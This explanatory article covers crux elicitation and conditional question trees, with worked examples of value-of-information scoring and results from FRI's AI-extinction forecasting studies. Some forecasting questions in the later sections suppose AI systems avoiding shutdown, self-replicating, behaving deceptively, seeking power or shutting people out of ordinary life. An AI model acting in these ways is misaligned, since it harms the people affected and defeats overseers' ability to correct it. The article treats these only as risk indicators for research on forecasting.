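# Conditional question trees and crux elicitation: finding the premise on which a low AI catastrophe forecast depends

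## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on one premise?

Crux elicitation is a family of methods for finding the beliefs on which a forecast depends. Someone gives a probability for a distant event, and an interview, questionnaire or debate then helps identify the nearer question whose answer would change that probability most. A conditional question tree is the accompanying diagram. Each node is a possible event, and each branch has a number showing how much more or less likely the distant event becomes if that event happens. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has applied both to the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or something close to it, this century.

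Many thoughtful people put the probability of an AI catastrophe well below 1%, but they can reach that figure in different ways. One forecaster may see a long series of obstacles to catastrophe, each moderately likely to hold. Another may be nearly certain of a single premise that, if true, makes everything else irrelevant. Both may give the same number, but the second forecaster's could be off by a factor of a hundred if they are mistaken about that premise.

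### An infection, and some vocabulary

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces its diagrams with a disease example, which can also illustrate most of the terms needed here. Suppose an infection is spreading through Ana's town, and she wonders whether she will catch it before spring. That is her *ultimate question*, U, and P(U) is the probability she gives to catching it. A *conditional probability*, written P(U|c), is the probability of U supposing that something else, c, is true. In the paper's tree, which uses made-up numbers, learning that a person has been vaccinated halves the probability of infection, and then learning that the person was exposed to the disease multiplies the halved probability by 3.5.

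Ana could catch the infection at the office, on the train, or from her son, who could bring it home from school. If her office shuts for the winter, she can't catch it there, but her P(U) may hardly fall because the other two routes remain. The closure is a *defeater*, a premise that, if true, blocks an argument or a route to the outcome. If Ana had the disease as a child and nobody catches it twice, her immunity is a *common-mode defeater*, a single premise that blocks every route at once. Engineers speak of a common-mode failure when one fault disables all the backups. The vaccine in the tree is weaker than either defeater because it lowers the risk without blocking any route.

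Ana may misremember her childhood illnesses, so she books a blood test. "Will the test find antibodies?" is a *crux question*, a nearer or narrower question whose answer would change her forecast of U. The premise is a belief she holds, while the crux question will have an observable answer by a known date. Forecasters call turning a premise into such a question *operationalization*. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030", where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI systems. Until someone defines "major", two people can watch the same events and still dispute the answer.

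### The dependence test

To test whether a forecast depends on a premise D, we suppose that D is false, keep the rest of the forecaster's view unchanged, and see how far P(U) rises. If it rises a great deal, D is a *load-bearing premise*.

The arithmetic rests on an identity that any consistent set of probabilities obeys:

P(U) = P(D) × P(U|D) + P(not D) × P(U|not D)

A forecaster who is 99% sure of D might think AI catastrophe is impossible if D is true and 50% likely if D is false. Their forecast is then P(U) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. If they supposed that D was false, their forecast would rise to 50%, even though their view of how dangerous AI would be without D had not changed.

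When D blocks every route, P(U) = P(not D) × P(U|not D), so supposing D false multiplies the forecast by 1 / P(not D). The forecast rises a hundredfold for someone 99% sure of D and tenfold for someone 90% sure. When D blocks only some of the routes, supposing it false multiplies the forecast by at most 1 / P(not D). For example, if a forecaster thinks D is as likely to be false as true, supposing it false can at most double the forecast.

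Another forecaster might also say 0.5%, but for a different reason: she thinks catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn, each with a 35% chance given that the earlier ones have. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.5%. If an opponent convinced her that one of the five was certain to go wrong once the earlier ones had, her forecast would rise only to about 1.5%.

The two forecasters are also exposed to different errors. If the one who relies on D should have been 95% sure of it instead of 99%, then, given their other estimates, their forecast should have been 2.5%, five times the stated one. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 95% or 99% sure of something.

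Forecasters can easily break the instruction to hold everything else fixed. When asked to imagine that D is false, a forecaster may also imagine faster progress or weaker governments, and the answer then reflects all of these changes together. The identity can be used to check the figures, because the parts have to add up to the stated whole. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first says 10%, then considers how likely a related event is and what would follow if it did or did not happen. The parts imply 13%, so the first number did not quite express the expert's view.

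Some people use "crux" for any event that would move a forecast a long way, however improbable. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls such an event a *red flag* and reserves "crux" for a question that moves the forecast a lot in expectation, after weighting the size of each move by its probability. For the forecaster who is 99% sure of D, discovering that D is false would be a clear red flag. The dependence test measures only the size of the move, not its probability, and this difference matters when researchers score questions.

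### Why asking for reasons is not enough

Asking forecasters for their reasons may not reveal what a forecast depends on. They usually answer, but a reason can be sincere, relevant and even correct without making any difference to the probability they give.

Let D be the premise that no AI system will ever pursue goals of its own. The forecaster at 0.5% might explain the figure by saying that governments will regulate AI, that progress will slow down, and that killing every human being is physically very hard. If a critic convinces the forecaster that governments will do nothing at all, catastrophe remains impossible in the 99% of cases where D holds. In the other 1%, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 50% to 60%. The overall forecast then moves only from 0.5% to 0.6%, so the critic has refuted a reason the forecaster really held but has learned almost nothing about why the forecast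 is low.

A list of reasons doesn't show how much each one affects the forecast, and the order in which people give them is a poor guide. The list may also omit the premise that matters most, because people tend to argue for what they expect others to dispute, and a belief held at 99% can seem too obvious to mention. We can get around this by asking for a second forecast that is conditional on the premise. The difference between the two forecasts measures how much the premise matters.

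### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, made the problem hard to ignore. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats, and 80 *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, next in mixed teams, and finally after seeing what other teams had said.

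The organisers defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The figures below come from Rosenberg and colleagues and from Karger's interview. "Experts" means experts in the relevant field.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
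| Nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes bring extinction by 2100 | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2030 |
| An advanced AI system exists | 2060 | 2046 |
| AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
| World output grows more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |

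The two groups' median forecasts of extinction from AI differ by a factor of about eight. General pessimism among experts cannot fully explain this, because the groups agreed almost exactly on risks such as asteroids, which have a historical record. They also had similar expectations of the technology. Their timelines differed by five to fourteen years, but both expected machines to do remarkable things within a few decades. Karger also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their medians differed widely on very few short-run questions. The big exception is economic growth, where experts thought an explosion roughly ten times as likely as the other group did.

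So the participants mostly agreed about what was coming but disagreed about whether it would kill people. They also had an incentive to try to settle this disagreement. Nobody can pay forecasters for accuracy about 2100, so the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's judgments, a method proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that bonuses went to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive rationales. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

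Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people seek confirmation of their views when embarrassing feedback is a more distant prospect. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. Replying to FRI's announcement, some participants blamed hasty notes from teammates, long waits for feedback, and comment threads too slow for such a complicated subject. The expert sample was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert median is therefore an unreliable guide to what AI researchers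 in general believed.

Later events have not settled who was right about 2100. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. But across the 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. The 2022 medians also predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

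Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. FRI's analysts summarized the part about AI and found that less worried people expected progress to slow, thought engineers would manage to align AI systems with human values, and doubted that anyone would deploy a system known to be dangerous. Any of these could be the premise that kept the forecasts low, or none of them. One participant later recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. That belief is a clear example of a common-mode defeater, because it applies to extinction from nuclear war and engineered plagues as well as AI. Arguments about scaling and alignment are irrelevant to a forecast that depends on it.

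The main tournament had no conditional question about extinction from AI, but the organisers included a few in a later survey, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports the answers. One question asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or to transform the world as deeply. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had, and only 23 AI experts answered, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, the question tests one popular candidate for D, the belief that such AI will not arrive in time. Supposing that belief false roughly quadrupled the superforecasters' median, but left it at a sixth of the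 experts'. The superforecasters' low forecast therefore depended partly on doubt about the arrival of powerful AI, and a good part of it depended on something else.

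## How is a crux question scored, and does the score find the load-bearing premise?

FRI's main score for crux questions, *value of information* (VOI), weights each possible change in a forecast by its probability, using a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an event would raise a forecast fourfold, a forecaster who gives it one chance in five can expect to learn something by watching for it, but one who gives it one chance in a million can't.

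### Value of information

The measure is *entropy*. If someone gives probability p to a yes-or-no question, their entropy is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is highest at a probability of 50%, where it equals one bit, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. At 20% it is 0.72 bits, and at 0.1% it is 0.0114 bits.

The VOI of a crux c is the entropy of the forecast now, minus the average entropy once the forecaster knows how c resolved:

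VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

One superforecaster in the conditional-tree study gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.1%. They gave 0.5% to an event in which AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, and said their extinction forecast would rise to 10% if it happened. FRI asks only for these three numbers and uses the law of total probability to calculate the fourth, P(U|not c), which is the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. Here it is (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about 0.05%.

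The entropy of the superforecaster's 0.1% forecast is 0.01141 bits. If the event happens, the forecast rises to 10% and its entropy rises to 0.469 bits, because a 10% forecast is far less certain than a 0.1% forecast. If the event doesn't happen, entropy falls to 0.00623 bits. Weighting these two values by their probabilities, 0.5% and 99.5%, gives an average of 0.00855 bits, so the VOI is 0.00286 bits.

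It may seem odd that the alarming answer counts against the question in this sum. We can write the same quantity so that every change of mind counts in its favour. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a new probability q lies from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is the improvement a forecaster can expect in their *log score* (the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened) if they switch from p to q and q is right. For the superforecaster, the divergence is 0.529 bits if the event happens and 0.00022 bits if it doesn't. The weighted average is again 0.00286 bits.

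The two methods agree for any consistent set of forecasts. With p = P(U), the divergence is the sum of two terms, −H(q) and −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Over the two possible answers to the crux, q averages to P(U), because the present forecast must equal the average of the possible later ones. The second term therefore averages to H(P(U)), so the average divergence is H(P(U)) minus the expected entropy, which is VOI.

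The same number is the *mutual information* between c and U. To calculate it, we divide the probability of each of the four combinations of answers by the product of the two answers' separate probabilities, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each by its combination's probability. The probability of the crux's answer cancels inside the logarithm, so the average equals the expected divergence. Mutual information is zero exactly when c and U are independent.

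The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only when averaged over both answers. McCaslin and colleagues equate them for a positive answer alone, but their own superforecaster is a counterexample, since a positive answer would raise that person's entropy. Their published scores average over both answers, so the error doesn't affect them. It would affect scores based on a single observed change, such as estimates of VOI from market prices. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scandal that cuts a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so the news would get a negative score if measured by the fall in entropy, while the divergence is 0.737 bits.

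### Percent of maximum

A question can't be more informative about U than U itself, so VOI can't exceed H(P(U)). *Percent of maximum VOI*, or POM VOI, is VOI divided by that maximum. For the superforecaster it is 0.00286 / 0.01141, or 25%, which means they expect the answer to remove a quarter of their uncertainty about extinction from AI.

Without this correction, low forecasters would nearly always have low scores, because someone at 20% has about 63 times as much entropy to lose as someone at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But with the logarithm alone, the divergence for the second change is still almost nine times as large as for the first. The order reverses only when we divide by the maximum, which gives 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second.

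The division also makes POM VOI the same whatever base is used for the logarithms. For a forecaster at 0.1%, Rosenberg and colleagues give a ceiling of 0.0034, rather than the 0.0114 calculated above, because they use base-10 logarithms.

A crux question can score high without revealing anything about the forecaster's reasoning. For example, "Will AI cause human extinction by 2099?" would score nearly 100% as a crux for extinction by 2100. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, therefore bans cruxes whose resolution criteria overlap with those of the ultimate question.

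The essay also recommends leaving inconsistent forecasts as they are, on the grounds that a crux must have been informative if thinking about it changed someone's view of U. Suppose a forecaster gives U a 10% chance, thinks about a crux, and then says 13% whether or not the crux happens. The answer can't change their forecast, yet the essay's formula would give the question about 1.4% of the maximum score. That score reflects what the forecaster learned by thinking about the question, so it would mislead a researcher deciding which events to watch.

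### Relative risk and the share of the risk

*Relative risk*, P(U|c) / P(U), is a simpler number that helps show where a score comes from. It is the factor by which the forecast rises if the crux happens. For the superforecaster it is 100.

The *share of risk* passing through the crux is

P(c) × P(U|c) / P(U)

which here is 0.005 × 0.1 / 0.001, or 50%. Half of the superforecaster's probability of extinction lies in futures where AI systems have first shut many people out of ordinary life. By Bayes' rule, the share equals P(c|U), so an interviewer could also ask for it directly: "If you learned that AI had wiped out humanity, how likely would you think it that this had happened first?" The phrase "passing through" doesn't imply causation. The event might be a step on the way to extinction or only a symptom of whatever leads there.

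The share is P(c) multiplied by relative risk, so it means little until we compare it with P(c). The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a package of data and code, includes the answers of a participant with the alias Eve. She gave AI catastrophe a 3% chance and a question about AI-driven cyberattacks a 15% chance of resolving positively, and she would stay at 3% if it did. The share of her risk passing through the cyberattacks is therefore 15%, the same as for any irrelevant event with a 15% chance of happening. For her, the question has a relative risk of 1 and a VOI of zero.

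Rosenberg and colleagues' example of a relatively good question shows the same thing less starkly. A forecaster at 20% thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show self-replicating, shutdown-avoiding behaviour by 2030, and would move to 28% if it did. About 49% of this person's risk lies in scenarios where the crux occurs, almost the same share as for the superforecaster, yet POM VOI is only 2.1%, against the superforecaster's 25%. An event that is 35% likely would account for 35% of the risk even if it were unrelated to catastrophe, whereas the superforecaster's event accounts for half the risk despite being only 0.5% likely.

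### A load-bearing premise can score badly

The forecaster from the dependence test, whom we'll call Marta, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% because she is 99% sure of a premise D that rules it out and thinks it is 50% likely if D is false. Felix also forecasts 0.5% and also thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if D is false, but he is 99.99% sure of D. The possibility that D is false therefore contributes only 0.005 percentage points to his forecast, and the rest comes from routes to catastrophe that D doesn't block.

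D is equally load-bearing for Marta and Felix under the dependence test. But a question that would settle whether D is false has a POM VOI of about 78% for Marta and about 0.6% for Felix.

Now suppose both give a more ordinary question a 40% chance of resolving positively, and a positive resolution would raise their forecasts by half, to 0.75%. That question scores about 1.3%. On Felix's list, it ranks above the premise without which his forecast would be a hundred times higher.

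| Forecaster and crux | P(U) | P(c) | Forecast if c happens | Relative risk | Share of risk | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster: AI shuts people out of ordinary life | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| Forecaster at 20%: AI replicates and avoids shutdown | 20% | 35% | 28% | 1.4 | 49% | 2.1% |
| Marta: D is false | 0.5% | 1% | 50% | 100 | 100% | 78% |
| Felix: D is false | 0.5% | 0.01% | 50% | 100 | 1% | 0.6% |
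| Marta or Felix: the ordinary question | 0.5% | 40% | 0.75% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.3% |

VOI depends on the risk the forecaster still sees. Felix has ruled out nearly all the risk that would exist without D, so learning about D could explain very little of the remaining 0.5%. The dependence test adds back the risk he has ruled out.

If D blocked every route for Felix too, his forecast would be 0.005%, all of it from the chance that D is false, and the same question would have a POM VOI of about 87%. So POM VOI can find a common-mode defeater even when the forecaster is almost certain of it. Raw VOI does this less well, since Felix's would be about a fiftieth of Marta's. POM VOI tends to miss a premise that blocks the main route but leaves a small risk from other routes. This must be common, because few people think there is only one way for things to go wrong.

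Even a true common-mode defeater needs a question that would settle it, and that is difficult with a 2030 deadline. Suppose that if Marta's premise is false, there is only a one in ten chance that anyone finds out by then. A positive answer would still take her forecast to 50%, but the probability of that answer falls from 1% to 0.1%, and POM VOI falls from 78% to about 6%. Her forecast still depends on D just as much. A low score for a near-term question may therefore mean either that the premise is unimportant or that the evidence will come late.

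VOI uses the forecaster's own P(c), which is a more basic problem when the aim is to examine a very low forecast. If Felix should have been 99% sure of D instead of 99.99%, and his other judgments were sound, the question would have scored about 32% instead of 0.6%. A critic would want to investigate whether Felix is overconfident about D, but that overconfidence would push D to the bottom of his list.

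Relative risk avoids this problem because it doesn't shrink as the forecaster becomes surer of D. But as FRI collects it, it isn't quite the dependence test, which holds the rest of the forecaster's view fixed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their forecasts "conditional on this question resolving positively", and judged from the written explanations that most people had also considered what else they would infer about the world from such an event. They give the example of new AI regulation, which might make catastrophe less likely. A forecaster who hears that Congress has passed it may still conclude that AI has become frightening, and raise their forecast. An event can therefore have high relative risk because it is a good warning sign, even if it isn't a premise of the forecast.

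### Rival measures

The idea of estimating the value of an answer before hearing it is much older than its use on AI. Dai and colleagues trace it to the decision theory of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and to Ronald Howard's "information value theory" (1966), in which the value of information is how much it is expected to improve a decision. FRI's version is a special case in which the only decision is what probability to report and the payoff is the log score. Earlier, in 1956, Dennis Lindley had proposed the expected reduction in entropy as a measure of how informative an experiment would be.

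Dai and colleagues name two other families of measures and note that they can rank the same questions differently. *Diagnosticity* uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an answer is if U happens than if it doesn't. *Impact* is the average size of the change in the forecast, in percentage points, in either direction.

Felix's two questions show how much the rankings can differ. Likelihood ratio puts D far ahead, with 199 for a finding that D is false against 1.5 for a positive answer to the ordinary question. Impact puts the ordinary question ahead by a factor of twenty, since Felix expects it to move his forecast by 0.2 percentage points on average, and D by 0.01. VOI also puts the ordinary question first, but only by about two to one.

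Dai and colleagues report that Rosenberg's team preferred VOI to likelihood ratios because likelihood ratios ignore the probability that the crux will happen. That objection is sensible when choosing questions for a forecasting platform, but ignoring that probability is an advantage when the aim is to find out what keeps Felix's forecast so low. Felix and Marta have the same likelihood ratio for D, and their forecasts depend equally on D.

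### What the 10% rule leaves out

A consistent forecaster can't expect a likely event to raise a low forecast very far. In the identity behind the dependence test, P(c) × P(U|c) is one of two parts that add up to P(U), and the other can't be negative. P(c) × P(U|c) therefore can't be more than P(U), and dividing by P(c) gives

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

Relative risk therefore can't exceed 1 / P(c), and a forecast reaches that limit only if catastrophe is impossible without c. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the limit with Adeeb, who gives extinction one chance in a million. If he is consistent, he must think there is at most one chance in a thousand that he will ever learn something that raises his forecast to 0.1%.

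This limit applied to the interviews for the conditional-tree study. Interviewers asked people for events that were at least 10% likely and would raise their forecast a lot. If someone's forecast is 0.1%, such an event can raise it to at most 1% (0.1% / 10%). The superforecaster's 0.5% event, which would raise the forecast to 10%, would not have qualified. Neither would a finding that a premise was false, if the interviewee was more than 90% sure of that premise.

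The same rule doesn't restrict a worried forecaster. For someone at 20%, the ceiling is 200%, so they can name a 10% event that would make them certain of catastrophe. Only the skeptic has to leave out the events that would change their mind most. Most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed were above 10%, so the rule rarely restricted them. It would restrict a study of people who think AI catastrophe very unlikely, which is where the search for a hidden premise matters most.

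The tree structure loosens the restriction after the first event, because the 10% could be conditional on the events before it. A skeptic at 0.1% might name a 10% event, then a second that is 10% likely if the first happens, then a third that is 10% likely if both happen. The ceiling on the skeptic's conditional forecast would rise from 1% to 10% and then to 100%. This helps if the forecaster's confidence comes from a series of obstacles that could be overcome one at a time. It helps much less if the confidence comes from an all-or-nothing belief, such as that no machine could ever have goals of its own, which may not break down into steps that each have a 10% chance.

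McCaslin and colleagues also say the interviewers should have asked for P(c) but didn't. Without it, nobody can check an answer against the ceiling during the conversation. Their later survey asked for it and prompted people to revise their answers when P(c) × P(U|c) exceeded P(U). An interviewer looking for a load-bearing premise could drop the 10% rule and instead ask a forecaster at 0.1% what would take them to 50%. A consistent forecaster can give that event a probability of at most 0.2%, and the interviewer would learn what the event was.

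### Cruxes and red flags

The 10% rule makes sense because each question takes time to write and forecast, and a question that will almost certainly resolve "no" usually teaches people very little. If Felix's own probabilities are right, following the question about D would, 9,999 times out of 10,000, move his forecast only from 0.5% to 0.495%. The ordinary question would move it either up to 0.75% or down to 0.33%. The expected update is the right target for choosing what to monitor, and VOI measures it. Skeptics can still find useful questions under the rule. For someone at 0.1%, an event with a 10% chance can have a POM VOI of up to 29%, which is higher than that of the superforecaster's striking event.

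This defence works less well for someone who has to act on the forecast than for someone who wants the best possible log score. Imagine an official who shares Felix's forecasts and would intervene only if the probability of catastrophe reached 10%. The ordinary question has no value to this official in Howard's original sense, because they would not intervene at either 0.33% or 0.75%. The question about D has some value because one of its answers would change the decision, even if that answer is unlikely.

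Rosenberg and colleagues therefore list red flags separately from cruxes. One of the skeptics' red flags was a pair of disasters in which AI systems kill large and growing numbers of people by 2030. If that happened, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but this red flag ranked low on VOI because the median skeptic gave it only a 0.2% chance. They also list "green flags", events that would make people much less worried. The inequality does not limit these, since even a very likely event can reduce a forecast to nearly zero.

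A list of red flags is a better place than a VOI ranking to look for load-bearing premises, but the list could go on indefinitely. Felix's forecast would also rise sharply if he supposed that every government on Earth had decided to build AI to kill people, but an interviewer would learn little from that. One way to tell which improbable events are worth arguing about is to find someone who doesn't think they are improbable.

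### Scoring a disagreement

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is a score for two people at once. It measures how much closer together they can expect to be after a crux resolves. We first need a measure of how far apart they are. If their probabilities are a and b, FRI uses

gap(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

which is what each would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's view, if the other were right. VOD is then the gap now minus the average gap afterwards:

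VOD = gap now − [w × gap if c happens + (1 − w) × gap if it doesn't]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(c). To find it, we multiply their odds and take the square root. Dividing VOD by the present gap gives a percentage of the maximum, as with VOI. A crux is *convergent* if its VOD is positive, meaning the two people can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and *divergent* if its VOD is negative.

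Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and she puts AI doom at 60% either way. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. His forecast of doom is 1%, but it would be 60% if AGI arrived and 0.4% if it didn't. The gap between their doom forecasts is now about 1.28, in base-10 units. It would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so the compromise probability of AGI is 50% and the expected gap is about 0.77. VOD is therefore about 0.52, which means the question is expected to remove around 40% of their disagreement.

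Although this result is called "expected," neither Alice nor Bob expects it. Alice thinks AGI is nearly certain, so she expects almost all of the disagreement to disappear. Bob thinks AGI will almost certainly not arrive, and by his probabilities the gap should grow from 1.28 to about 1.52. The crux counts as convergent because the formula averages their probabilities of AGI, even though each thinks the other is badly wrong about it.

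When two people agree on the probability of a crux but only one of them would change their forecast on learning the answer, the crux can't be convergent. For example, if one person's forecast is 20% and they think the answer is equally likely to move it to 10% or 30%, while the other person will stay at 0.1% either way, the gap between them grows more with a move to 30% than it shrinks with a move to 10%. On average, it widens by about 4%. A question that one side finds very informative may therefore increase the disagreement if the other side thinks it is irrelevant.

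The question about D scores much higher when Felix's forecast is compared with a second person's. Suppose Greta agrees with him about how likely catastrophe is if D is true, and also if D is false, but thinks D is as likely to be false as true. Her forecast is about 25% and his is 0.5%. Once they know whether D is true, they will give the same forecast, so the question has 100% of the maximum VOD, compared with 0.6% of the maximum VOI on Felix's own list.

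Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much each camp expects the other to learn, by combining one side's possible changes of mind with the other side's estimate of P(c). If we score Felix's question using Greta's 50%, the result is about 31 times the most Felix could expect to learn from any question. A critic can therefore pick out D from Felix's long list of improbable events without first persuading him that D might be false. But the critic must doubt D, and both the critic and Felix must accept that the question would settle it.

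## Which questions moved AI experts and superforecasters in the conditional-tree study?

A critic can pick D from Felix's list of improbable events only if D is on it. McCaslin and colleagues collected candidates for such a list in a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and was published in August 2024. They interviewed people who had thought hard about AI risk, turned their answers into forecasting questions, and measured how much learning the answer to each question would change the views of two groups with very different forecasts. Their ultimate question was extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament.

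### An hour with each expert

The team interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. They had hoped to balance experts who expected powerful AI within thirty years with experts who expected it later, and to have people above and below a 10% chance of extinction in both groups. But they found their experts through funders and personal contacts, who recommended others in turn, and most of these experts were worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%. The team included the three superforecasters, who were all below 10%, to offset this imbalance. Only one expert put the chance below 1%, although AI experts who think extinction very unlikely would be the obvious people to ask about a hidden defeater.

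Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained conditional trees in ten minutes or less and offered $1,000 if a question from the conversation was among the most valuable in the project. The interviewee gave a P(U) and named the main forces that might push it up or down over the coming decades. To find the first node, the interviewer asked for events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would raise P(U) a lot. After some minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the ideas back. The interviewee picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and said what P(U) would become if the resulting event happened.

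They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, so the finished tree followed one path of increasingly alarming signs. Many interviewees expected powerful AI too soon for those dates to be useful, so the interviewers soon let people choose their own. If someone's forecast was already very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead. On average, the events experts chose would have multiplied their forecasts by 1.89.

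Several experts said that stepping through successive dates made them think in new ways. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not fit their views into the format, and the team sometimes could not use their answers. People also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events when the interviewers wanted more likely, mundane ones. The team considered this a problem, though such events might be useful to someone looking for a hidden premise.

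### From a worry to a question

The interviews produced loose ideas, and a team of question writers then gave them exact criteria. One expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives, for instance through a blacklist, causing significant harm and getting only a feeble response. In the finished version, the question resolves positively if AI systems in some country do any one of five things by 2030:

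- keep at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

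This is "AI shuts people out of ordinary life", the superforecaster's event from the scoring example. The thresholds make it much easier to judge whether the event has happened, but they also change what the expert proposed. The criteria no longer include the feeble response. They also don't require the AI to act against anyone's wishes, so a repressive government that used software to enforce a travel ban could satisfy them. The writers were told to avoid criteria that made either answer too improbable, because such questions have low VOI, and they sometimes dropped conditions for that reason.

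The process yielded 75 questions, although 15 entries in the published list never received resolution criteria. To narrow them down, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Five people who knew the worried experts well stood in for them, but predicted their views poorly. The team kept eleven questions. Most had scored well with one group or the other, or looked likely to change the disagreement between them. The team chose two at random from the bottom half of both groups' rankings to check how well the filter worked. It also added the most popular AI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, for each of two periods.

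The same eight superforecasters went through these thirteen questions again, with instructions to spend about twenty minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question had only four to six expert answers. The superforecasters later received a survey with two more of the interview questions and eight more from the platforms.

### What moved each group

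The superforecasters' average P(U) was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%. No superforecaster was above 1%, and all but one of the experts were at 5% or more. With so little overlap, nobody can tell whether a difference between the groups comes from their level of concern, their profession or their forecasting skill.

The table gives group averages for the most informative questions and for a few that divided the groups.

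| Question | Superforecasters: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk | Experts: POM VOI | P(c) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds weakly (2050) | 6.34% | 6% | 23 | not asked | – | – |
| AI shuts people out of ordinary life (2030) | 3.55% | 16% | 13 | 1.26% | 37% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.68% | 33% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 17% | 1.2 |
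| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI (2050) | 1.59% | 38% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.37% | 39% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 25% | 0.8 |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively (2030) | 0.98% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.85% | 66% | 1.1 |
| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard, politicians pay little attention (2070) | 0.54% | 38% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 19% | 4.2 |
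| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 34% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| A machine outscores graduate students in a broad exam (2040) | 0.14% | 53% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 60% | 1.4 |
| AI buys goods for companies without human involvement (2030) | 0.02% | 35% | 1.0 | 0.98% | 54% | 1.6 |

The superforecasters' top two questions are about harm that AI has already done, while the experts' top two are about whether anyone has managed to align AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, on FRI's sister project, reports a similar split, but the two projects shared many participants, so they aren't independent evidence.

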